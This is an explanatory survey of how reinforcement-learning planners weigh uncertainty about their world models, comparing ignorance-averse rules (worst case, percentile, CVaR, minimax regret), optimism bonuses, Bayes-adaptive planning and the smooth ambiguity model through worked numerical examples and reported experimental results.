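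The way people build the range can add more caution. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a single action has three possible outcomes, two worth 0.25 and one worth −1. The bad outcome has a mean probability of about 0.05. With δ = 0.2, the paper puts the percentile value at 0.17. The usual range, a region around the mean probabilities wide enough to cover 80 percent of the posterior, guarantees only 0.025. That figure comes from a model in which the bad outcome has a probability of 0.18, and the posterior chance of a probability that high is under 2 percent. The planner was meant to guard against all but the worst 20 percent of models, but this range in effect makes it guard against all but the worst 2 percent.

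Behzadian and colleagues use the same problem to show that the shape of the range matters as well as its size. The action's value does not depend on how the probability divides between the two good outcomes, so the range can be wide in that direction without lowering the guaranteed value, provided it is narrow in the direction of the bad outcome. In their version, changing the shape raised the guaranteed value from −0.06 to 0.16. Lobo and colleagues calculate the percentile at each step from posterior samples, without using a range, which still gives a lower bound but a less cautious one. They also show that the usual ranges can grow with the number of states in the problem, which would make planners more cautious in larger worlds for no good reason.

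### Conditional value at risk

CVaR is a plan's mean score over the worst fraction α of the posterior, for a stated α. Over the worst 20 percent, B scores 0, because model 3 makes up all of that fraction. Over the worst 50 percent, B scores (0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 70) / 0.5 = 42. A scores 60 and C scores 40 in both cases, so the planner picks A. B ties with A at 80 percent and beats it above that. Unlike the percentile, CVaR changes gradually with α and reflects how low a plan scores under the worst models.

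CVaR also treats hedging sensibly. In the two-supplier example, the worst 5 percent for a single supplier consists of 4 percentage points of total failure and 1 of success, which gives a score of 20, while the split order scores 50.

There is a second way to calculate the same number:

K(π) = min over q of Σₘ q(m) V(π, m), where 0 ≤ q(m) ≤ p(m)/α and the q(m) add up to one

Here an opponent may change the posterior p into any other set of weights q, as long as no model's weight rises by more than a factor of 1/α. With α = 0.5, the opponent can double model 3's weight to 0.4 and model 2's to 0.6, and B is worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 70 = 42. Sharma and colleagues use a theorem that extends this to a whole family of rules, called coherent rules. Each one values a plan at its lowest average over some set of alternative posteriors. So a planner with a coherent rule still averages, but with the least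 favourable weights it considers credible. This fits the original argument for aversion well, because α can represent how wrong the posterior might be.

CVaR also depends less on ensemble size than the minimum does, at least with large ensembles. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023) describes a version by Chen and Bowling in which the planner draws N models and averages the plan's k lowest values. This average is easier to optimise than a percentile, and as N grows with k/N fixed, it approaches CVaR for the fraction k/N. For the plan with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the expected score is 69 for the worst 1 of 10 models and about 65 for the worst 10 of 100, and it hardly falls after that. The expected minimum falls from 69 with 10 models to 50 with 100.

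CVaR ignores everything outside its worst-case fraction. With α = 0.2, B would score 0 even if it were worth a million under models 1 and 2. In *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020) criticise the percentile criterion for a similar reason and use a "soft-robust" criterion that balances the mean against the tail. This takes the good models into account but is again NP-hard to optimise. If the planner scores B by a weighted mean of its model average and its CVaR over the worst 20 percent, B beats A only when the model average gets more than about 91 percent of the weight.

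### The mean minus a multiple of the deviation

Another rule subtracts a penalty for the spread of a plan's values:

K(π) = mean − κ × standard deviation

B has a mean of 66 and a standard deviation of 34.1, so it scores below A once κ exceeds about 0.18. C has a lower mean than A and a nonzero standard deviation, so it never beats A. At κ = 0.5, the scores are 60 for A, 49 for B and 47 for C. The rule is popular in planning with ensembles because it uses only two statistics and has a single setting to adjust.

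Its weakness is that it penalises good surprises along with bad ones. Suppose someone improves plan A so that it is worth 100 under model 3 and still 60 under the other two. The new plan has a mean of 68 and a standard deviation of 16. With κ = 1 it scores 52, so the planner chooses the old plan, although the new one is at least as good under every model. A bigger improvement would lower the score further, because the standard deviation grows faster than the mean. In this example, any κ above 0.5 leads to the same mistake, however large the improvement.

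Caution cannot justify this choice, since the planner would not regret taking the better plan under any model. Rigter makes the same criticism of rules that penalise the variance. One fix is to count only the shortfalls below the mean, and Rigter lists one such rule, the mean-semideviation, among the coherent ones. If the planner penalises each plan by the square root of its average squared shortfall, the improved plan scores 60.8 and beats the original.

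### Minimax regret

The regret of a plan under a model is the difference between its value and the value of the best plan for that model. Minimax regret chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest:

R(π) = maxₘ [ max over π′ of V(π′, m) − V(π, m) ]

| Plan | Regret under model 1 | Regret under model 2 | Regret under model 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
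| C | 50 | 10 | 0 | 50 |

The planner picks A again, this time because A is never far from the best available plan, not because it never does badly, which was the reason under the worst-case rule. The two rules can lead to different choices. If A were worth 45 under every model, it would still have the best worst case, ahead of C's 40. But its largest regret would be 55, and a planner using minimax regret would pick C.

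Rigter calls minimax regret less conservative than the worst-case rule. It also works better when a model predicts that every plan will fail equally badly. No plan has any regret under that model, so the model doesn't affect the choice, whereas under the worst-case rule it would make all plans look equally bad.

But minimax regret ignores posterior weights too, and its choice depends on which other plans are available. Suppose the planner adds a plan that is worth 120 under model 3 and nothing under models 1 and 2. Minimax regret rejects this plan because its largest regret is 90. But the plan raises the best value under model 3 to 120, so A's largest regret rises to 60 while C's stays at 50, and the planner switches from A to C. Regret is also not a knowledge equivalent, because A is worth 60 under every model but its score is 40 or 60 depending on the alternatives.

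### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, consider the worst case among only the most likely models. Their agent ranks its models by posterior probability and keeps them, most likely first, until their total weight exceeds a threshold β. It then picks the plan with the best worst case among those models. With β = 0.7 in the three-plan example, the agent keeps models 1 and 2 and picks B, which is worth at least 70 under both. With β = 0.9, it also keeps model 3 and picks A.

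An agent this cautious would seldom try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a person or a program that people already trust. At each step the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor act. It also lets the mentor act if every option leaves its own worst-case value at zero, the lowest possible reward.

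Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world and the true mentor are both on the agent's lists. They then prove that in the long run the agent's plan is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. Their safety result is that if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause an event that has never happened before. The designers do not have to describe the event or even think of it, but a program within certain limits on time and memory must be able to detect it.

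The proof relies on a pessimistic twin of the true model, a second model that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until then, both models fit the data equally well, so the twin's weight stays at a fixed fraction c of the true model's weight. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the twin on its list. Any plan that would cause the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either finds a better plan or lets the mentor act.

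The probability that this protection lasts for the agent's whole life is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior weight of the true model. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a guarantee of 95 percent requires a β of 0.9999995. Such an agent would take very unlikely models seriously, and with an ensemble of ordinary size nobody could implement it. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while at the start, since the data would raise the true model's weight before the agent takes over.

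The results have other limits. The performance result holds only in the long run, with no bound on how long that takes, and the agent is computable in practice only for very simple classes of models. The protection also covers good events, so the agent would tend to avoid discovering a new cure unless the mentor had done something similar first. The agent can still do better than the mentor, though. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

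*Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023) extends the approach to agents that learn by imitation. If an event is unlikely when the demonstrator acts, its probability is also limited when the imitator acts.

### Ignorance alone, or ignorance and risk together

All the rules so far work on plan values, so they are averse to ignorance and neutral about risk. If A yielded 120 or nothing with equal probability under every model, none of them would mark it down. Rigter considers this natural when the planner will carry out the plan many times, so luck evens out.

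The ignorance-averse view is less natural when each run matters. In *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) describe an automated taxi that can be delayed by traffic conditions unknown in advance or by bad luck with the lights. A passenger who misses a train doesn't care which caused the delay. They therefore apply CVaR to the total return of a run, which varies both with the model and with chance. Averaged over the worst 20 percent of runs, the gamble that yields 120 or nothing scores 0, while a sure 60 scores 60.

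Rigter and colleagues show that this amounts to averaging after an opponent has shifted the probabilities, with a single budget for both kinds of uncertainty. The opponent can raise the probability of a bad model and the probability of bad luck within that model, as long as the product of the two factors is at most 1/α. With α = 0.05 the limit is 20, so the opponent could make a bad model five times as likely and bad luck under it four times as likely. The planner can also learn and adjust its actions during the run, so this is a cautious form of Bayes-adaptive planning.

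They tested the method on a betting game, in which a player starts with 10 units of money and can place a bet in each of six rounds. The player does not know the chance of winning, but the prior makes a win on the first bet ten times as likely as a loss. The results over 2,000 games show what the caution costs:

| Planner | Average final money | Mean of the worst 20% | Mean of the worst 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
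| Maximises the average | 59.4 | 17.1 | 0 |
| Maximises CVaR at 20% | 46.8 | 20.1 | 0 |
| Maximises CVaR at 3% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The planner with the 20 percent setting gave up 12.6 on average to gain 3 in the bad games, and that gain is only about twice its standard error. The planner with the 3 percent setting finished with almost exactly its starting money. At that setting the opponent can multiply probabilities by 33, more than enough to turn a one-in-eleven chance of losing into a certainty, so the planner has no reason to bet.

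The trade-off was better in a navigation task with uncertain travel times. The 20 percent setting lowered the average return from 50.2 to 38.3 and raised the mean of the worst 20 percent from 21.5 to 27.8. The 3 percent setting lowered the average to 29.6 but raised the mean of the worst 3 percent from 5.6 to 23.5. A designer who could not tolerate a single very bad journey might well accept the lower average.

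A single budget suits people who care only about the final result, but it doesn't allow for different attitudes to ignorance and to risk. Some planners mainly guard against risk. *RiskZero*, for example, learns a model of its environment and searches for plans that avoid rare but very poor returns, whether or not rival models would disagree about them. In *Risk-Averse Zero-Order Trajectory Optimization*, Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2021) use an ensemble of models to mark plans down for randomness in their outcomes and up for disagreement between the models. They found that their planner had to separate the two to perform well.

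## The ignorance-seeking view: mark plans up where models disagree

An ignorance-seeking planner gives up some average value for a plan that could turn out much better than its average. In the three-plan example, the best-case rule picks C because it is worth 100 under model 3, even though its model average is 8 points below B's. This looks like wishful thinking if the planner acts only once, but there is a good argument for favouring such plans if it will act again. When the models disagree about a plan, its result will help to show which of them is right.

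### Mistakes that correct themselves

Suppose a commuter's usual road takes 30 minutes, and there is a back road they have never tried. An optimist who wrongly thinks the back road takes 20 minutes will drive it once, find that it takes 40, and return to the usual road, having lost 10 minutes. A pessimist who thinks it takes 40 minutes, when it really takes 20, will never try it, and so will lose 10 minutes every day without finding out.

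*Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) describes how a planner can get stuck in this way. If the planner fits the most likely model to its data and always follows the best plan under that model, the model can end up correctly predicting the results of the actions the planner takes but not of other actions. The planner never takes those other actions, so it never gets the data that would correct the model. Control theorists have studied this trap, which they call the closed-loop identification problem, since the 1970s. Errors do lasting harm when they make a good untried plan look bad. A deliberate bias towards uncertain plans counters such errors, whereas an ignorance-averse planner would experiment even less.

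### Best cases, upper quantiles and bonuses

The simplest ignorance-seeking rule values a plan by the model under which it does best:

K(π) = maxₘ V(π, m)

Like the worst-case rule, this rule ignores the posterior weights, but its scores rise instead of falling as models are added to the ensemble. The planner will choose a bad plan if a single model wrongly predicts success, and the rule failed in the driving tests of Filos, Tigas and colleagues.

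People therefore limit the rule to plausible models. *SOMBRL* (Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard form, in which the planner keeps the models with high posterior probability and searches for the plan and model that together give the highest value. If it keeps only models 1 and 2, it picks B.

An upper quantile sets the limit separately for each plan. It is the highest value that the plan reaches with at least a stated posterior probability, so it is the percentile criterion with a large δ. If that probability is 20 percent, C scores 100 and wins. At 25 percent, C's score drops to 60 and B wins with 90. Averaging a plan's values over the part of the posterior where it does best is less abrupt. This is CVaR applied to the upper tail instead of the lower one.

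The most common rule adds a bonus for the spread of a plan's values:

K(π) = mean + β × standard deviation

Here β is a positive number that the designer sets. The table compares the rules on the three plans.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 60 | 90 | 100 | C |
| Upper quantile, 20 percent | 60 | 90 | 100 | C |
| Mean over the best half | 60 | 90 | 76 | B |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 60 | 100.1 | 80.7 | B |

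With β = 1, B scores 100.1, although it is worth at most 90 under any model. A planner using this rule would choose B over a guaranteed 95. This happens because the standard deviation counts values below the mean as well as above it. About three quarters of B's variance comes from model 3, under which B is worth nothing, so the rule treats a possible failure as if it were a possible success. Making B worse can even raise its score. If B were worth −100 under model 3, its mean would fall to 46, but its standard deviation would rise to 73.5 and its score to 119.5.

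The rule is more sensible when a plan's values are spread evenly around the mean. For a normal distribution, the mean plus one standard deviation is the 84th percentile. For lopsided values like B's, the planner can instead count only the deviations above the mean. B then scores 83.1 and C scores 76.8. With this change, a plan cannot score above its best case as long as β is no higher than 1.

### The neutral reply: count what the planner will learn

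A neutral theorist can accept the argument about the commuter and still deny that disagreement between models has any value of its own. As with the look inside the urn, the value comes from the chance to make a better decision, and a planner can include that value in the average.

Suppose plan B is unavailable and the planner chooses between A and C twice. Also suppose that each run yields exactly the plan's value under the true model, so a single run of C shows which model is true. A planner that averages over the models separately in each round compares 60 for A with 58 for C, and picks A. Since A yields 60 under every model, the planner learns nothing and makes the same choice in every later round, however many there are.

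Now compare strategies for both rounds together:

| Strategy | Model 1 (0.5) | Model 2 (0.3) | Model 3 (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| C, then the better plan | 100 | 120 | 200 | 126 |

Trying C loses 2 points on average in the first round and gains 8 in the second, because the planner can stay with C if model 3 is true and return to A otherwise. A planner that averages the totals will therefore explore, even though it doesn't value uncertainty itself.

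This is Bayes-adaptive planning. The planner treats its own posterior as part of the situation it is in, and works backwards from the last round:

Wₙ(p) = max over π of { Σₘ p(m) V(π, m) + E[Wₙ₋₁(p′)] }

Wₙ(p) is the most that a planner with posterior p can expect from n more rounds, and p′ is its posterior after seeing the result of plan π. W₀ is zero. For C in the first round, the two terms are 58 and 68. For A they are 60 and 60, because A's result leaves the posterior unchanged. In the fuller version that Sharma and colleagues describe, the best strategy chooses each action based on everything observed so far.

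Ghavamzadeh and colleagues use the example of an online shop that can show a customer either the product it currently expects to earn most from or a different one, to learn what customers like. Adaptive planning compares the two in terms of profit by adding the extra profit the shop can expect later from knowing more to the second product's expected profit. The shop then explores only as long as the information is worth its cost.

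The difficulty is computation. With 10 actions and 10 possible results for each, there are 100 possible histories after one round and 10 billion after five. Exact solutions exist for special cases. The best known, which Sharma and colleagues mention, is the Gittins index for repeated choices among independent options. An option's index is the guaranteed payment per round that would be as good as having the option available.

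If each round counts 10 percent less than the one before, C's index is 85. A sure 85 in every round is worth 850 in total. Trying C once, then keeping it if it yields 100 and taking the sure 85 otherwise, is worth 58 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 850 + 0.2 × 1,000), which is also 850. So a strictly neutral planner marks C up from 58 to 85, and someone who saw only those two numbers might conclude that the planner liked ignorance.

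### When the bonus is more than an approximation

On this reading, a bonus of β standard deviations is an easily computed estimate of what information is worth, so the right β depends on how much use the planner can make of the information. In the two-round example, the information from C is worth 8 points, or 0.35 of C's standard deviation. It would be worth 80 points, or 3.5 standard deviations, if ten rounds followed the trial, and it is worth nothing in the last round. No fixed β can therefore be right throughout. A planner that still adds the bonus to its last decision, or in a world where nothing it learns carries over, prefers uncertainty for its own sake.

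Researchers often train separate policies (rules for choosing actions) for gathering data and for evaluation. In *Learning to Plan Optimistically*, Seyde, Schwarting and colleagues train the data-gathering policy on the mean plus a bonus and the evaluation policy on the mean alone. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) make the same division in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*. This fits the neutral reading, since only the data-gathering policy needs to account for what its actions will reveal.

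The bonus should also disappear when there is nothing left to learn. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) proves that a class of bonuses aimed at ignorance rather than chance signals gains in information and shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain about its environment. Shrinking to zero in this way is necessary for a good approximation but not sufficient, because an agent can gain a lot of information that is useless to it.

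Suppose the only choices are A and a new plan D, which is worth 55 under model 1 and nothing under the other two. D's mean and standard deviation are both 27.5. With β = 1.5, D scores 68.75, so the planner picks it over A, although A is better under every model. No result from D could make it worth choosing again. An adaptive planner would not run D even once, since D's Gittins index, with the same discount as before, is only 50. Seyde and colleagues make a similar point about a walking robot. Its models agree about how to walk but not about the details of falling over, and the robot doesn't need to resolve that disagreement.

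Another defence of optimism does not treat it as an approximation. Suppose the choice is still between A and C, but model 3 has a lower weight and models 1 and 2 share the rest in the ratio 5 to 3. With the same 10 percent discount, an adaptive planner tries C only if model 3's weight is above about 3 percent. Below that, it runs A forever, and if model 3 is true, it loses 40 points every round without finding out. An optimistic planner that still counts model 3 as plausible tries C once and loses at most 20 points by doing so.

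Sukhija and colleagues prove a general guarantee of this kind. Their planner simulates each policy in its average model and, at every step, adds to the reward a multiple λ of its uncertainty about what happens next. If λ is large enough, the resulting score is very probably at least as high as the policy's true return, for every policy at once. The planner follows the policy with the highest score, so that score is at least as high as the best achievable return. The planner's shortfall from the best return is therefore at most the amount by which the score overestimates the chosen policy's true return. This overestimate can be large only if the policy goes where the model is uncertain, and following the policy then collects data there. Over N attempts, the total shortfall grows more slowly than N for many common classes of dynamics, so the average shortfall goes to zero.

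The proof assumes continuous dynamics of limited complexity and a model whose uncertainty estimates are reliable. It does not require the planner's prior to be a good guide to how likely each possible world is, which makes it attractive to someone who distrusts the posterior. But the losses can add up when there are many long shots. With a hundred untried plans like C, an optimist could lose up to 2,000 points on trials that a neutral planner would consider unjustified at odds of one in a hundred.

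Distrust of the posterior was also the best argument for ignorance aversion. The choice between seeking and aversion depends on whether the planner can recover from a bad trial. The commuter who tries the back road loses ten minutes, but a doctor who tries an uncertain drug may kill the patient. Adaptive planning handles both cases if the models describe the harm correctly, because a strategy that might end the task early is scored lower for the later gains it could lose.

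Sharma and colleagues show that a designer can combine adaptive planning with a separate attitude to ignorance by applying the attitude to the totals for the whole task. In the two-round example, staying with A totals 120, while trying C totals 100 in the worst case and 200 in the best, so a worst-case planner stays with A and a best-case planner tries C. Exploring therefore doesn't prove that a planner has an ignorance-seeking attitude, which shows only when the planner accepts a lower average over the whole task in exchange for a better best case.

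### One model, many estimates

The study of model-value inconsistency by Filos and colleagues is useful here because it tests all three attitudes with the same signal, the spread of the estimates that an agent gets by running its one model forward for different numbers of steps. The estimate after k steps is

vₖ = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ v(sₖ)

where r₁ to rₖ are the predicted rewards, sₖ is the predicted state, v is the value function and γ is the discount. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the value function puts the current state at 50. The model predicts a reward of 5 and a next state worth 60, so the one-step estimate is 5 + 0.9 × 60 = 59. If it then predicts another reward of 5 and a state worth 80, the two-step estimate is 5 + 4.5 + 0.81 × 80 = 74.3. The three estimates have a mean of 61.1 and a standard deviation of about 10.

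Filos and colleagues call this set of estimates an implicit value ensemble. The estimates differ in unfamiliar states because each combines the two networks in a different way. In some agents, they also differ because training fits each estimate to a different target. The agent's score is again the mean plus β times the standard deviation, but β can now also be negative or zero.

To check that the disagreement tracks ignorance, they trained an agent on a limited number of levels from five video games and tested it on new levels. The disagreement was low on the training levels and higher on the new ones, and training on more levels reduced it on the new ones, as we would expect of ignorance.

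They tested a positive β on a simulated walking robot that learns from camera images. In the original task, the robot earns up to 1 point per step for standing upright and moving forward. They made the task harder by setting every reward below a threshold to zero, so that a clumsy beginner gets no sign of progress. The base agent was Dreamer, a program that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined runs. These are the average returns over three runs, out of a possible 1,000:

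| Agent | No threshold | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 1,000 | 720 | 570 | 80 |
| Dreamer with plain planning | 1,000 | 540 | 240 | 40 |
| Planning with the mean | 1,000 | 860 | 690 | 210 |
| Planning with the mean plus bonus | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 330 |

At a threshold of 0.3, the bonus raised the return from 690 (standard error 70) to 1,000, a clear gain even with three runs. At 0.5, the difference between 210 and 330 is less than one and a half times its standard error. Much of the improvement over plain planning came from averaging alone, which raised the return from 240 to 690 at the 0.3 threshold. The bonus was also small. Filos and colleagues tried five values of β between 0.05 and 10, and 0.1 worked best.

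They also compared the method with ordinary ensembles. At the same threshold, an explicit ensemble of value functions with a bonus reached 980, but an explicit ensemble of models reached only 730. So how well a bonus works depends partly on how the agent measures disagreement.

In another test, agents moved around a grid of 25 cells. The training data came from random moves and left out one corner cell. An agent that always chose the action with the most disagreement was more likely to reach the missing cell than one that moved at random, and did about as well as an agent with an explicit ensemble. An agent that always chose the action with the least disagreement was less likely than the random one to reach the cell. It still avoided the cell when the chance of a random action replacing its own was raised from 10 to 50 percent. The test shows that the disagreement signal can steer an agent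 towards unfamiliar places or away from them. It doesn't show how well the rule balances disagreement against reward, because the grid had no rewards.

With β at zero, the agent plans on the mean of its estimates. Filos and colleagues tested this on five simplified Atari games, again with three runs each:

| Game | One-step estimate only | Five-step estimate only | Mean of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
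| Asterix | 15.1 | 7.1 | 18.3 |
| Breakout | 13.8 | 4.2 | 22.0 |
| Freeway | 49.1 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Seaquest | 4.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Space Invaders | 53.9 | 28.6 | 97.3 |

The mean was clearly better than the one-step estimate in four games and level with it in Freeway. Filos and colleagues interpret this as approximate averaging over models. The explanation may be simpler, since averaging several error-prone estimates of the same quantity usually reduces the error, whether or not they represent competing beliefs about the world.

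### Planning towards uncertainty in learned world models

Sukhija and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between a bonus and round-by-round averaging. They trained an ensemble of models and ran one planner that maximised the average return over the ensemble and another that added a bonus for disagreement. On tasks with rare rewards, such as driving an underpowered car up a hill, only the planner with the bonus succeeded. They also taught a real radio-controlled car to park by drifting. An existing method without the bonus learned the task in only one of five attempts, and in the other four it settled on not moving. With the bonus, the car learned to park within 20 trials. In simulated tasks where the reward gave steady feedback, the two methods did about equally well. The neutral account predicts this, because the planner learns enough in those tasks without seeking information.

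The theory determines how large the bonus should be, but Sukhija and colleagues, like most researchers, tune its weight instead. In their experiments with simulated robots and video games, they tuned it automatically.

Mete and colleagues build the optimism into the choice of model. In the original version, which Kumar and Becker proposed in 1982, the planner scores each model by how well it fits the data plus α times the best return possible under it, and adopts the model with the highest score. In the three-plan example, if fit is measured by the logarithm of the posterior weight, the planner adopts model 3 and plan C when α is above about 0.09, and model 1 and plan B otherwise. α's influence has to fade as data accumulate, but slowly enough to get the planner out of the commuter's trap.

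For large neural networks, Mete and colleagues add a training term that shifts the model's predictions slightly towards outcomes with higher rewards. On a benchmark of 26 Atari games with about two hours of play each, this raised the average score of DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, from 97 to 153 percent of human level. But two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for about 97 percent of the increase. In Krull, a few very high runs doubled the average, while the median fell. In Private Eye, a game with rare rewards, the average nearly doubled but the median did not change. The evidence for better exploration is therefore weaker than the overall average suggests, although the return also nearly doubled in a longer test on Private Eye.

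Mete and colleagues set the amount of optimism, α, to 0.0001 and found that 0.1 ruined performance on a test task. Making the model lean towards good outcomes, unlike adding a separate bonus, also makes it a poor guide to what a plan is really worth, so a designer who needs an accurate estimate has to get it elsewhere.

Every method of this kind depends on a good measure of ignorance, and ensembles do not always provide one. Diaz-Bone and colleagues trained ten networks on clusters of data points and found that the networks agreed even in the gaps between clusters. A planner given a bonus for disagreement would get no bonus for exploring those gaps. To correct this, they add a fixed random function to each network, which training can cancel out only near the data. Their agent, which learns values directly without a model, explored more and earned higher returns than strong competing agents,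 including some that use models.

The opposite error is to mistake chance for ignorance. *Enter the Void* (Sundar, Luo and Wang, 2025) adds a planner to DreamerV3. The planner simulates 256 possible futures and follows the one with the best combination of predicted reward and entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's predictions are. With the planner, DreamerV3 scored about 20 percent higher in Crafter, a survival game, finished mazes faster, and did better on three of six control tasks.

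But entropy is high for a fair die the model understands perfectly. It can also be low where the agent is badly ignorant, for example if a door opens only after an action the agent has hardly ever tried. Sundar and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Some of the gain may also have come from planning itself. In most tests, the part of their system that decides when to replan did about as well when it learned from reward alone as from entropy alone. The exception was a hopping robot with rare rewards, where it failed without entropy.

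In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) show that an agent seeking information can harm itself by trying to predict random outcomes. Their agents explored a grid of solid floor, slippery ice and deadly lava. The agent rewarded only for expected information gain discovered the most cells, but it often died because it kept returning to the ice, where no amount of data could make its movements predictable, and slid into the lava. An agent also rewarded for control over its next position still explored most of the grid, and discovered more cells per death. Planners that mark plans up for ignorance and down for noise, like the one Vlastelica and colleagues built, address part of this problem. But the information-seeking agent also had no reason to avoid dying except that death cut its exploration short. An adaptive planner with a task to complete would have counted each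 death as the loss of all the reward it could still have earned.

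## One formula with an adjustable attitude

A single formula can produce averaging, marking plans down and marking them up. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002) proposed it in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, and economists have called it the smooth ambiguity model since the paper appeared in a journal in 2005. The designer chooses one curve, and its bend sets the planner's attitude to ignorance.

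### The attitude function

The planner puts a plan's value under each model through a rising curve φ, the attitude function. It averages the results over the posterior and then converts the average back to the original scale:

K(π) = φ⁻¹( Σₘ p(m) φ(V(π, m)) )

Converting back doesn't change which plan ranks highest, but it makes the result a knowledge equivalent. Plan A is worth 60 under every model, so its knowledge equivalent is 60 whatever the curve.

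Suppose φ is the square root. The square roots of B's values are 9.49, 8.37 and 0, with a weighted average of 7.25. Squaring that gives 52.6, well below B's model average of 66. C comes out at 56.0, so the planner picks A. If φ is the square instead, B comes out at 74.3 and C at 62.3. Klibanoff and colleagues prove the general result that concave curves, which flatten as they rise, correspond to aversion to ignorance, and convex curves, which get steeper, correspond to seeking it. A straight line gives the model average.

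In their model, a plan's value is an expected utility, which already includes the person's attitude to risk. They justify a second curve with the example of a person who has consulted several experts. The person guesses that a particular expert has a 20 percent chance of being the best informed, but may trust that guess less than a 20 percent chance in a lottery with known odds, and so act more cautiously on it.

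Since φ always rises, a plan scores higher than another if it does better under some models with nonzero posterior weight and no worse under the rest. Neither the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation nor the mean plus a bonus guarantees this.

### The exponential rule

Klibanoff and colleagues measure aversion at each value by how sharply the curve bends there relative to its slope, −φ″/φ′. For the square root this coefficient is 0.01 at a value of 50 and shrinks as values rise, so a planner with this curve becomes less cautious. In the example it prefers A to B, but if every plan also came with a guaranteed 1,000, it would value A at 1,060 and B at about 1,066, so it would switch to B.

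They prove that only two kinds of attitude function rule out such switches, straight lines and exponentials. With an exponential curve, the formula becomes

K(π) = −(1/a) log Σₘ p(m) exp(−a V(π, m))

The coefficient a is the same at every value. A positive a makes the planner ignorance-averse, a negative a makes it ignorance-seeking, and as a approaches zero the formula approaches the model average.

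For B with a = 0.01, the exponentials of −0.9, −0.7 and 0 are 0.407, 0.497 and 1. Their weighted average is 0.552, and its logarithm is −0.594. Multiplying by −100 gives a score of 59.4, so B drops just below A. The table gives the scores for other coefficients.

| Coefficient a | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (averse) | 60 | 16.1 | 46.1 | A |
| 0.01 (averse) | 60 | 59.4 | 55.6 | A |
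| 0 (neutral) | 60 | 66 | 58 | B |
| −0.01 (seeking) | 60 | 71.0 | 60.8 | B |
| −0.1 (seeking) | 60 | 83.8 | 84.2 | C |

The planner switches from B to A at a coefficient of about 0.009, and from B to C at about −0.096. Choosing C requires a strong preference for ignorance, because C's best value is only 10 points higher than B's and much less likely.

For small coefficients, the score is approximately the mean minus a/2 times the variance. Marinacci uses the same kind of approximation for the ambiguity premium. When a is 0.01, the approximation gives B a score of 60.2, which is close to the exact 59.4 but incorrectly places B above A.

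As a grows, the lowest value dominates the sum, and the score approaches the worst case. At a = 1, B is worth 1.6. Klibanoff and colleagues prove that the worst-case rule is the limit of their model as aversion grows without bound, and note that the best case is the limit in the other direction. At any finite a, the posterior still affects the score. If model 3 had a weight of one in a million, a planner with a = 0.1 would value B at 77.8 and choose it, whereas a worst-case planner would not.

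But the exponential rule is very sensitive to extreme values. Suppose B were worth −1,000 under model 3, and the other two models shared the remaining weight in the ratio 5 to 3. With a = 0.01, B would score 77 if model 3's weight were one in a million and −97 if it were one in 10,000. B's model average would be above 82 in both cases. So the rule, like the percentile criterion, depends on the tail of the posterior, where an ensemble is least accurate.

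### The adversary who pays

The exponential rule has a second form, which Hansen and Sargent derive from doubt about the prior. Imagine an adversary who may replace the posterior p with any other weights q in order to make a plan look bad, but who must pay for each departure. The payment goes to the plan's score:

K(π) = min over q of { Σₘ q(m) V(π, m) + (1/a) Σₘ q(m) log[q(m)/p(m)] }

The last sum is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. It is zero when q equals p.

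To find the adversary's best choice, consider moving a little weight from one model to another. This changes the plan's average value and also changes the payment. At the minimum the two changes cancel, which means that V(π, m) + (1/a) log[q(m)/p(m)] must be the same number for every model. Call it K. Solving for the weights gives

q(m) = p(m) exp(a[K − V(π, m)])

The weights must add up to one, so K must equal the exponential formula. K is also the minimum, because the whole expression is an average of a quantity that equals K under every model.

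For plan B with a = 0.01, the adversary raises the weight on model 3 from 0.20 to 0.36 and lowers the others to 0.37 and 0.27. B's average under these weights is 52.0, and adding the adversary's penalty of 7.4 gives a total of 59.4. Under CVaR, an adversary can also change the posterior, but there is no penalty up to a fixed limit and no change is allowed beyond it. With a negative a, the adversary becomes a friend who moves weight towards the models that favour the plan, and the penalty is subtracted from the score. At a = −0.1, the friend raises model 3's weight for plan C from 0.20 to 0.97.

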